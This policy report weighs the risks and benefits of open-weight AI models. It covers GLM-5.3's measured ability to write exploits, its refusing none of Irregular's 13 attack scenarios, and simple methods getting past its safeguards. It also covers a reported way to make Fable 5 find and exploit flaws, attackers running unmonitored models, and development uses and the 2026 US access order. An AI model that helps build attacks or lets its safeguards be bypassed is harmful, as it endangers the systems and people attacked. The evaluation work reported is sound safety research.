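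Z.AI delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes to safety evaluations and security hardening. During that time, chosen security partners tested the model in controlled settings. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says the company initially limited its most sensitive security functions to partners and verified users. Once the weights were public, those limits could apply only to Z.AI's own service.

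In a statement carried by traeai, the company argued for release on the grounds that such capabilities help defenders "identify weaknesses earlier, validate risks, and accelerate remediation", while acknowledging clear risks of misuse. Two weeks is long enough to run a set of tests and perhaps repair the most urgent flaws, but it is short for companies that have to check a repair before installing it on critical systems.

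Several organisations then tested the public weights. CAISI's assessment of 17 September found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

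GLM-5.3 came closest to the frontier in Anthropic's own test. It produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), against 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference that small could easily be chance. Simple methods also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of Anthropic's attempts, but failed against Claude.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had argued for keeping such models behind safeguards, so it had reasons to emphasise the danger. Z.AI had the opposite incentive, but the two companies agreed fairly closely on what the model could do. Z.AI reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.AI and CAISI did not use identical set-ups, though their scores for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart.

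Scores for finding flaws deserve more caution. When Irregular hid new flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 often recalled the original code from its training and used it as a clue. Such recall contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and it wouldn't be possible with private code the model had never seen. Closed models also recall original code, so this may inflate all the models' scores without changing their ranking much.

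How much GLM-5.3 added depends on the baseline. The following differences use Z.AI's ExploitBench scores:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Difference made by GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the best earlier open-weight model | 32.2% | 22.2 points higher |
| Mythos 5, if attackers could use it freely | 78.0% | 23.6 points lower |
| Mythos 5 or Fable 5, with safeguards working | Unknown | Unknown |

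The last row is the relevant one for most attackers. It has no number because nobody knows how much help an attacker can get from a closed model before the provider intervenes. If the safeguards work as well as Anthropic's tests suggest, an attacker's real alternative was nearer to K3, and the release added a lot of risk. If skilled groups can regularly get past the safeguards, the release added less risk from those groups, though it still gave them privacy.

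Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, puts most weight on that privacy. Criminals who run a model on their own machines could direct teams of AI agents through each stage of an intrusion without a provider watching. On this argument, a weaker model that nobody monitors can be more dangerous than a stronger one that is monitored. The argument is plausible for criminals who can afford the hardware, or a host that doesn't check what its customers are doing.

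OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned after the launch that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that such alarm may be excessive, because K3 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench. That is reasonable for K3, but GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on the same test.

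### What defenders did with the lead time

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. In the meantime, the organisations with early access through Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

That large number of flaws found is good evidence that defenders used their early access. But finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until the software's maintainers have confirmed it and published a repair, and the organisations that use the software have installed it. If a flaw affects 100,000 machines and the owners of 95% of them install the repair in time, 5,000 remain open to attack. Measuring what the lead time achieved would therefore require tracking the flaws until the repairs are installed.

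Publishing a patch can even increase the danger for a while, because it shows attackers what was wrong. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this situation by giving a model the flawed version of a program and its patch, then requiring it to build an attack. A model that does well could help people attack any organisation that is slow to update. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months, and that the time between discovery and exploitation would shrink.

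*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in late October, including some in the software platform GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert, who has often defended open models, cites a report that the emergency responders who deal with such flaws were overstretched, but sees this as a sign that the system is working, because researchers were finding old flaws faster and more people were helping to repair them.

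Both readings of Black October could be right. Repairing a flaw removes it permanently, so a period of frantic patching may leave software much safer. This is the strongest reason to expect defenders to gain from capable models in the long run. Defenders can also search their own code before release, with access to the full source and no need to hide. Attackers have the advantage during the transition because they need only one unrepaired machine.

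Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. A small company can search its private code with an open model without sending the code to anyone, and at $46 for a long run it can afford to do this often. It can also keep working when a provider's filters would have blocked the task, as Hugging Face did. But an organisation needs someone who can use these tools to benefit much from them. A clinic with an old server and no technician gains little, and it is exposed to every attacker who uses them. The lead time is therefore worth more when many organisations are in the clinic's position.

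### Why biology gives defenders less time

Biology has no equivalent of the software patch, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to reach people. A lead time of five months is useful to a software team but may make little difference to a vaccine programme. Some measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work earlier, but they depend on companies and governments in many countries.

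The evidence is also thinner. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and AISI cautions against applying it to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But the test didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss remains one of the few public worst-case tests of an open model in biology, but it describes the models of August 2025. At that time, OpenAI was already treating its closed system ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. In July 2026, CAISI rated the overall ability of GLM-5.2, an open model, as similar to that of a closed model released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Open models may therefore have reached High capability in biology too, although overall ability is not enough to establish this.

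The danger may grow more slowly with pathogens than with hacking, because a person making a pathogen needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and can't retry a failed experiment thousands of times overnight. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, the kind of help a novice would need most. Newer models are probably better at this.

These differences should affect developers' decisions. In hacking, a developer can reasonably weigh some added risk against the flaws that defenders will repair. In biology, defenders benefit too late to offset a mistake, so the decision to release must depend almost entirely on the worst-case test done beforehand. A developer that runs such a test only for hacking, where results are easier to score, will not have tested the risk where mistakes are harder to offset.

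### Whether anyone has traced serious harm to open weights

On 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert took this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. Black October and a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance followed a few weeks later, and Lambert returned to the question.

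Neither the disclosures nor the cryptocurrency theft is by itself evidence that anyone used an open-weight model. Lambert writes of "the cyber risks of AI models", which include closed models, and defenders find many of the flaws that are disclosed. Lambert also considers cryptocurrency a poor guide to whether AI is causing new harm, because thieves were robbing its exchanges long before these models existed.

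The study by 10a Labs found that people build criminal tools on open models, including programs for fraud and malware. These tools are evidence of intent and some ability, but they don't show how much damage they did or whether their makers could have done as much without AI.

The lack of a traced attack is weak evidence of safety, because such attacks are hard to trace. Suppose investigators could identify the model in one of every 20 serious attacks that used open weights. After ten such attacks, there would still be a 60% chance that they had not identified a single one:

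0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The comparison is also misleading in the other direction, because misuse of closed models is easier to document. The best-documented AI attack, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, involved Claude, and Anthropic could describe it in detail because the attackers' conversations were on its servers. If the same group had used an open model on its own computers, the victims might have noticed the break-ins, but no company would have had the conversations. Investigators would have had to find the attackers' machines or recognise a model's work from the traces it left.

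## Who benefits in lower-income countries

Supporters of open weights argue that free models let people in poorer countries use and adapt AI they could not otherwise afford. Some African developers have saved a lot of money this way. But the best-known trials of whether chatbots improve health, schooling or income used closed models and had mixed results.

### Counting users and counting models

Microsoft publishes quarterly estimates of how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI. For the second quarter of 2026, it estimated the share at 16.2% in the Global South (roughly Africa, Latin America and most of Asia) and 28.8% in the Global North, according to IT之家's Chinese summary, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The first-quarter shares were 15.4% and 27.5%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The gap therefore grew from 12.1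 to 12.6 percentage points, although use rose slightly faster in the South in relative terms (5.2%, against 4.7%).

These averages hide how few people use AI in the poorest countries. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that adoption was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) puts low-income countries' share of ChatGPT use at less than 1%.

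Microsoft estimates generative AI use by scaling up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to each country's working-age population, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains. Someone who asked a chatbot one question in three months counts the same as someone who relies on it every day. The estimates don't distinguish open models from closed ones or measure whether anyone benefited from AI. They are probably least reliable in countries where most people go online by phone and few own a computer that runs Microsoft's software.

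Counts of adapted models are a better guide to what developers prefer. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 83,000 derived from Google's open models. Munga, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models because of cost, access and control. On this account, they chose the models for these practical advantages rather than because they are Chinese, and competitive American models could win them back.

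Hugging Face's count is global, so it doesn't show how much of this work takes place in Africa. It also includes repackaged copies. According to the site's report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of other people's models. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. Most uploaded models have hardly any users, and 1.5% of the site's repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Lambert and Brand (2026) combine several measures and find that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, but their regional totals show where the models came from, not who downloaded them.

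Records of programming work come closer to showing where people build AI software. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compared how often developers in different countries uploaded code for AI projects to GitHub, the main site for sharing software. India had more of these uploads than any high-income country except the United States, and middle-income countries as a group were only slightly behind high-income countries. However, India has a very large population, and the measure counts uploads whether or not anyone uses the software.

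### What the three routes cost

A small company that wants to build a product on AI can choose among three routes:

| Route | Cost before the first customer | Cost per request | Who keeps it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | Low | The developer's price | The developer |
| Open model on another company's servers | Low, plus any fine-tuning | The host's price, often much lower | The host |
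| Open model on the company's own machines | Hardware, installation and any fine-tuning | Mainly electricity | The company |

An open model usually takes more work to set up. It pays off once the savings on each request add up to that initial outlay:

break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ (closed model's price per token − open model's running cost per token)

Take a fixed cost of $25,000, which is roughly what one Kenyan entrepreneur spent on developing and maintaining a product based on an open model. On demanding work, the break-even point comes early. In AISI's hacking tests, a task that both models always solved cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro:

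$25,000 ÷ ($12.50 − $0.28) ≈ 2,050 tasks

On simple work, the company may never break even. The World Bank reports that a million tokens from a model about as good as the original ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 by late 2024. If a model of that quality is good enough, an open one can save at most $0.07 per million tokens:

$25,000 ÷ $0.07 ≈ 357,000 million tokens

If each question and answer uses 1,000 tokens, a service for farmers would have to answer about 357 million questions to recover the outlay. At the 2022 price, it would have needed to answer 1.25 million. The cost argument is therefore strong for difficult tasks and for products that need a lot of adaptation, but it has become weak for simple tasks.

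Open models may be part of the reason closed ones became so cheap. The World Bank argues that free alternatives push companies to keep their prices low or offer better value. If so, open models also benefit people who have never downloaded one. Low prices may not last, though, because the World Bank also notes that AI companies are currently selling below cost to gain market share. If prices rise, a company that has built its product around one provider could find it expensive to switch.

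Buying hardware makes sense only for heavy use or for data that must stay on the premises. Suppose a server and someone to maintain it cost $3,000 a month, and a closed model costs $5 per million tokens. Ignoring electricity, the server breaks even at 600 million tokens a month. A group of clinics with 10,000 consultations a month, at 5,000 tokens each, would use 50 million tokens and pay the closed provider $250. These prices are illustrative, but the server and its maintenance would have to be more than ten times cheaper to change the result. Renting a machine by the hour avoids paying for one that sits idle.

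The price of an answer can also mislead. Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation, which trains health workers, advises governments to measure the cost of each successful task (Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*). One way to calculate it is:

cost per successful task = (price of an answer + cost of checking it) ÷ share of answers that are right

Suppose an open model costs 1 cent per answer and is right 70% of the time, a closed model costs 5 cents and is right 95% of the time, and a nurse's time to check each answer costs 10 cents. Each correct answer then costs about 16 cents with either model, even though the closed model's price is five times as high. If nobody checks the answers, the open model looks much cheaper, but its mistakes can harm patients.

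### JibuDocs

The $25,000 figure comes from Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur who built JibuDocs, a tool that turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Simons used a Chinese open model and about a million legal files. In Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), Simons estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and calls this "absolutely the difference between having a business and not having a business."

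This is one founder's estimate, and Xinhua is China's state news agency. The estimate works out to more than $1 per file with Claude, against 2.5 cents with the open model. If Claude costs $10 per million tokens, a dollar buys 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, and few legal files are that long. Simons may have been counting repeated passes over each file, or years of customers' searches. A cheaper closed model might also have been good enough. Still, if the estimate is ten times too high, the closed model would have cost $100,000, four times what Simons spent. The open model probably did save money, but a fortyfold difference is hard to believe without a breakdown of the costs.

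Other companies mix open and closed models. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, uses GLM models from the Chinese company Z.AI alongside Western ones. It found that the GLM models did about as well as the Western ones on high-volume work, such as extracting data and answering customers, at lower cost. This arrangement makes sense for a company that can send routine work to a cheap model and difficult cases to an expensive one, but it needs staff who can tell routine work from difficult cases.

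### Sunflower and the choice of a base model

In Uganda, Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google research scientist, developed Sunflower, a language model that supports more than 30 Ugandan languages and gives farmers weather updates and advice in their own languages. He tested American and Chinese models before building it on Alibaba's Qwen 3, which handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt with local data.

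Munga adds to Xinhua's account that the developer has since used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing to run. They fit on phones, and developers can train them on speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. A farmer with a suitable phone could ask a question aloud and get an answer without an internet connection.

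Both Qwen 3 and Gemma have open weights, so Mwebaze's experience shows the value of having several open models to choose from. A developer who has collected good examples of Ugandan languages can use them to train one model this year and a better one next year. Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model would also allow some adaptation, but the resulting model would stay on the provider's servers, so people couldn't use it on a phone without a signal. There are also fewer hosted services to choose from as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service.

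MORENA is an attempt to do without a foreign base model. The South African startup Vambo AI trained it from scratch on 12 African languages, English and French, and published the weights in October. It has 1.5 billion parameters and takes up about 3 gigabytes at the usual precision. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), Vambo AI co-founder Isheanesu Misi said it beats a Google model eight times its size at modelling African text.

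That is the developer's own claim, and predicting text well is different from answering questions correctly. Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning MORENA before use. MORENA's more certain advantage is how it divides words into tokens. Most models learned to do this mainly from English and a few other languages, so they split words in other languages into more tokens. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 50 in Yoruba, a Yoruba speaker pays two and a half times as much for the same question and waits longer for the answer. A model designed around African languages avoids much of this extra cost.

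Neither Mwebaze's tests nor Misi's claim shows how these models compare with the best closed ones. In 2024 David Adelani and colleagues tested models on 17 African languages in a benchmark called IrokoBench, and the best open model scored only about three-fifths as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both kinds of model have improved a great deal since, so that figure is out of date. But the gap suggests why a developer might start with a closed model and switch to an adapted open one only when the product has enough users.

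A shortage of text and recordings in local languages holds back every kind of model. Robert Lisinge of the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa told Xinhua that less than 1% of internet content is in African languages. In a World Bank survey, more than three-quarters of responding governments in low- and lower-middle-income economies named weak support for local languages as an important barrier to using AI. Companies can help by sharing data as well as weights. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes WAXAL, an open collection of African speech that Google released with African universities. Anyone can use it to improve any model, including those of Google's competitors.

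### Chatbots in clinics

Some of the largest trials are in health, and they show that better advice doesn't always lead to better health. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians an assistant based on GPT-4o that checked their decisions and warned them about possible mistakes. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the records, but their patients were not significantly more likely to feel better afterwards.

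The World Bank interprets trial evidence from Kenya similarly. An AI assistant there improved record-keeping and helped clinicians follow guidelines on the choice and dose of drugs, but did not significantly improve clinical outcomes. One explanation is that most patients in primary care recover anyway, so even a large trial may miss a benefit to the few who are seriously ill. Another is that the assistant has only the information the health worker has written down. If the worker overlooks a symptom, the assistant cannot take it into account, and it may also lack information about which diseases are spreading locally.

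In a Nigerian study that the World Bank describes, the model did not reliably catch missed diagnoses. The health workers found its feedback helpful but had trouble telling good advice from bad. This is a serious problem for clinics without a doctor, which need such help most but have nobody to notice when the model is wrong.

Research of this quality is rare. The World Bank cites a review that found 9,762 studies of AI-based digital health interventions. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and providers in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of those measured the tool's effect on patients' health, the quality or quantity of care, or its cost. The World Bank concludes that language models are not yet a priority for frontline health care.

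Specialised programs that read medical images have better results. At clinics in Bangladesh, AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, raised the number of patients screened per day by 39.5%. In Rwanda, patients who got an immediate result from an AI program were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral than those who had to wait for a person to grade the image. Speed mattered here as well as accuracy, because patients who have gone home may not come back.

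Even a good AI program can cost too much to be worthwhile if a clinic doesn't already have the equipment. An Indian government assessment of AI screening for tuberculosis in Maharashtra found that the software was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. But in lung health camps in Nigeria, adding AI screening to a symptom check found only eight more cases and raised the cost of screening significantly, largely because of the price of portable X-ray machines and software licences.

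These image-reading programs are far from frontier language models, and nobody in the dispute over open weights proposes to restrict them. Some come from commercial suppliers, but the one in Rwanda is on a free nonprofit platform. Governments use this older, predictive kind of AI much more than chatbots. Generative AI made up only 7.6% of the AI systems in the procurement records that the World Bank examined.

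### Tutoring and business advice

The evidence in education is more encouraging. The World Bank summarises randomised trials of AI tutoring in five countries, in which about 30 sessions raised learning by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. The World Bank equates this gain with at least 0.56 years of schooling, a large figure because a normal year in many low- and middle-income countries adds only about 0.21 standard deviations.

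Only part of this evidence comes from poorer countries. Ten of the 17 estimates behind the average are American. Those from Ghana, Nigeria and Türkiye are:

| Trial | Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, AI mathematics tutor | Mathematics test | +0.36 |
| Nigeria, chatbot | Total test score | +0.31 |
| Nigeria, chatbot | End-of-term exam | +0.21 |
| Türkiye, chatbot designed for tutoring | Exam without the chatbot | −0.05 |
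| Türkiye, ordinary chatbot | Exam without the chatbot | −0.09 |

In the Nigerian trial, De Simone and colleagues offered secondary-school students a six-week, teacher-guided after-school English programme with Microsoft's Copilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. Girls gained more than boys, and students with better starting marks gained more than the rest. A programme like this can raise the average and help girls catch up while widening the gap between strong and weak students.

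The Turkish results show what can happen with less guidance. Both chatbots helped students while they practised. When the students had to work alone, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one, probably because they had let it do the work. The version designed for tutoring mostly avoided this harm. The choice between an open and a closed model mattered much less here than lesson design and the presence of a teacher.

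The World Bank warns that published averages may be too high because researchers have run only a few pilot studies. A programme that works in a few schools with trained staff and reliable computers may work less well when a ministry extends it to thousands.

The clearest case of people losing out involves business advice. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After several months, the adviser had made no difference on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, for which generic suggestions are less useful. They may also have had less money to recover from a poor decision.

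### What closed-model trials imply for open weights

The strongest measurements of benefit come from models that run on a company's servers, a form of access that supporters of open weights consider inadequate. The three best-known chatbot trials, at Penda, in Nigeria and with the Kenyan entrepreneurs, all used OpenAI models run this way. The case for open weights in lower-income countries rests mainly on cost and control, and the evidence for it comes from individual projects such as Sunflower and JibuDocs.

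None of these trials compared a closed model with an open one, so they don't show that closed models are better for poor people. Researchers designed them when GPT-4 and its successors were among the most capable models and the easiest to connect to WhatsApp. Open models have since passed GPT-4 in ability, so a careful team could probably repeat the Nigerian programme with one. A patient or student would probably not notice the difference if both gave equally good answers.

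The choice between API access and open weights matters more after the trial ends. A research grant can cover the API bill for a few hundred students, but a ministry of education has to budget for millions. It may also have to keep children's data in the country or add a language that the developer ignores. Open weights make these steps easier, provided that someone pays to host the model and keep it up to date. A two-year comparison would be much more useful to a ministry than another short pilot. Some districts would get a closed model and others an adapted open one, and the study would compare total cost, exam results and breakdowns.

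### Electricity, connections, computers and skills

Free model weights don't help people who lack an internet connection or a suitable device. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that some 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa are offline, about two-fifths of the world's offline population. The region has 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, or about one-thirtieth of the world average per person. Only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI.

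Downloading a model does not provide the data centre needed to run it, as Sadki notes. An African developer who adapts a large open model will often have to run it on rented machines abroad, so requests travel over the same international connections as they would to a closed provider. Even a domestic data centre depends on chips that a few major powers control, according to the World Bank. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* argues that relying on other people's open models also leaves African developers dependent on the companies and countries that produce them.

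Small models get around some of these obstacles because they run on ordinary computers or phones. Messaging apps also help, because the phone only sends and receives text, whether the model is open or closed. Teachers in Sierra Leone preferred an AI assistant on WhatsApp to searching the web, partly because its answers used less mobile data. For people with a weak signal and a small data allowance, a closed model that someone else pays for may be more accessible than an open one they would have to install.

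Practical problems also spoil otherwise good projects. When researchers in Rwanda tested whether a model could make referral decisions from recordings of consultations, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete, which a more capable model would not have fixed.

The shortage of skills may be the hardest to overcome, and open models require more skills than closed ones. A company needs a programmer to use an API, but to run its own model it also needs people who can choose the model, fine-tune it, retest it afterwards and fix it at any hour. About 23% of India's formal firms say they use AI in some way. The American figure is 43%, and the two countries are further apart on advanced uses. Businesses in developing countries that don't use AI mostly cite lack of knowledge and high cost. The World Bank thinks that domestic obstacles like these hold back many developing countries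 more than geopolitics does.

### Gains within a country

When an open model lowers the cost of a product, the developer gains first. Simons has a business that might not otherwise exist, and Curacel spends less on each claim. Poorer people benefit only if some of the saving reaches them, for instance if lawyers who use JibuDocs charge less or take on clients they used to turn away. Competition makes that more likely, because a single supplier and its professional customers may keep most of the gain.

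Sunflower reaches poorer people more directly, because it is intended for farmers and works in their languages. But better-off farmers are more likely to own a smartphone and to have the money to act on advice about seed or fertiliser. The number of languages Sunflower supports does not show whether it has raised anyone's harvest or income.

Field trials and business surveys suggest that AI tends to widen existing gaps. In Kenya, owners of stronger businesses gained while owners of weaker ones lost. In Nigeria, students at all levels learned more, but the better students learned most. The World Bank finds that large firms in developing countries are ahead of small ones in using AI, especially for complex tasks. None of these results depends on whether the model is open, but open weights could add to the inequality because people who already have technical training benefit most from them.

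Automation also threatens a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries so far. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk from generative AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The share is lower because fewer people there do desk work, which also means that AI can help fewer of them do their jobs. A street trader or farm labourer is more likely to gain from better public services, such as faster screening at a clinic or a teacher with more time, than from using a chatbot at work.

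### Whether these benefits need frontier models

Most of the African projects described here use models well below the frontier. Qwen 3 dates from 2025, Gemma's smaller versions fit on a phone, and MORENA has less than a thousandth of the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The projects' success is a good reason to keep such models open, but a weaker reason to publish the most dangerous models, which a Ugandan farming service, for example, does not need.

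Today's open models will seem outdated in a few years, and the World Bank expects countries that rely on them to have to switch to newer ones repeatedly. The bank also reports that the share of notable new models with open weights fell from a peak of 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. If the decline continues, people like Mwebaze may have fewer good models to adapt.

The World Bank worries most about old models in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where criminals keep improving their tools. A bank in Lagos or a ministry in Kampala may need a near-frontier model to find flaws in its own software, but may struggle to qualify for an American company's vetted access. Openly releasing the model's weights would give these institutions access, but attackers would get it too, and institutions without the staff to install fixes quickly could face the danger well before they benefit.

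## Who can withdraw access, and what that has meant

A company that hosts a model can switch it off for every user within hours, for its own reasons or because a government orders it to. Amodei considers this power a safeguard, but customers who build on the model depend on how the company and its government use that power. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the public could use neither model for almost three weeks.

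### The June 2026 order

Three days after Anthropic launched the two models, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, Lutnick justified the requirement by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

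Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and gave no details of the security concern. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

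Later accounts disagree about several dates. Those below come from Anthropic, with two exceptions. CAISI (2026) gives the publication date of GLM-5.2's weights, and *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives the date for subscribers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners |
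| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 13 June | Z.AI gives GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.AI publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department allows Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

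The order came after the Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 find software flaws and exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow weakness and said recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

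Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out. The government never published the letter, which made that suspicion hard to confirm or dismiss.

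### Who lost access, and for how long

Ordinary users of Fable 5 went without it for about 19 days. They could still use older Claude models, so most of them had to switch models rather than go without AI. The switch may still have mattered a lot to a company that had rebuilt its work around Fable, though few companies could have done that in three days.

The loss was more serious for security teams, because Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest tool for finding flaws. Even parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, reportedly lost access, according to GovCon Wire. European bodies in Project Glasswing, including NATO, lost access without notice. The Next Web (2026) reports that when the British government asked for an exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance".

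It is less clear what the European Union lost. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The Next Web reports both that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been in talks about access and that it was one of the bodies that lost it.

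The first people to regain Mythos 5 were all at American organisations. Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, lifted the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were due to benefit. They had been without the model for two weeks. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

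Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. When the controls were lifted, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

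### What the order prevented

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 four days into the suspension, and some commentators took this as proof that the order was pointless. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, argues on weak evidence that an open model was now as good as Mythos at finding flaws. In the main independent test Sivesind cites, GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on one type of flaw against 32–37% for Claude Code, which is Anthropic's programming tool, not Mythos. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, a much weaker model than Mythos 5. So a foreign intelligence service could not have replaced Mythos 5 with GLM-5.2.

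But the order denied such a service something valuable only if the service had a much better way past Fable's safeguards than Amazon's. According to Anthropic, the technique Amazon found gave users nothing they could not get from other models. Nobody has published evidence of a better one. The government may have had some, since Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. Four members of Congress had asked for that assessment in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick. They also asked whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability.

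The suspension led Anthropic to add a new classifier for the reported technique, which also wrongly blocks more routine programming. Switching the model off worldwide seems unnecessary for this, because a provider can change a classifier while people are using the model. The administration might answer that Anthropic acted only after it could no longer offer the model.

If the order had stayed in force, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have given foreign attackers a comparable tool about five months later, with no provider watching them, while foreign defenders would still have lacked access to the American one. A permanent order would therefore have delayed attackers, and the value of that delay would have depended on whether defenders abroad could use it to prepare. The order made that harder by cutting off allied governments and their security teams along with everyone else.

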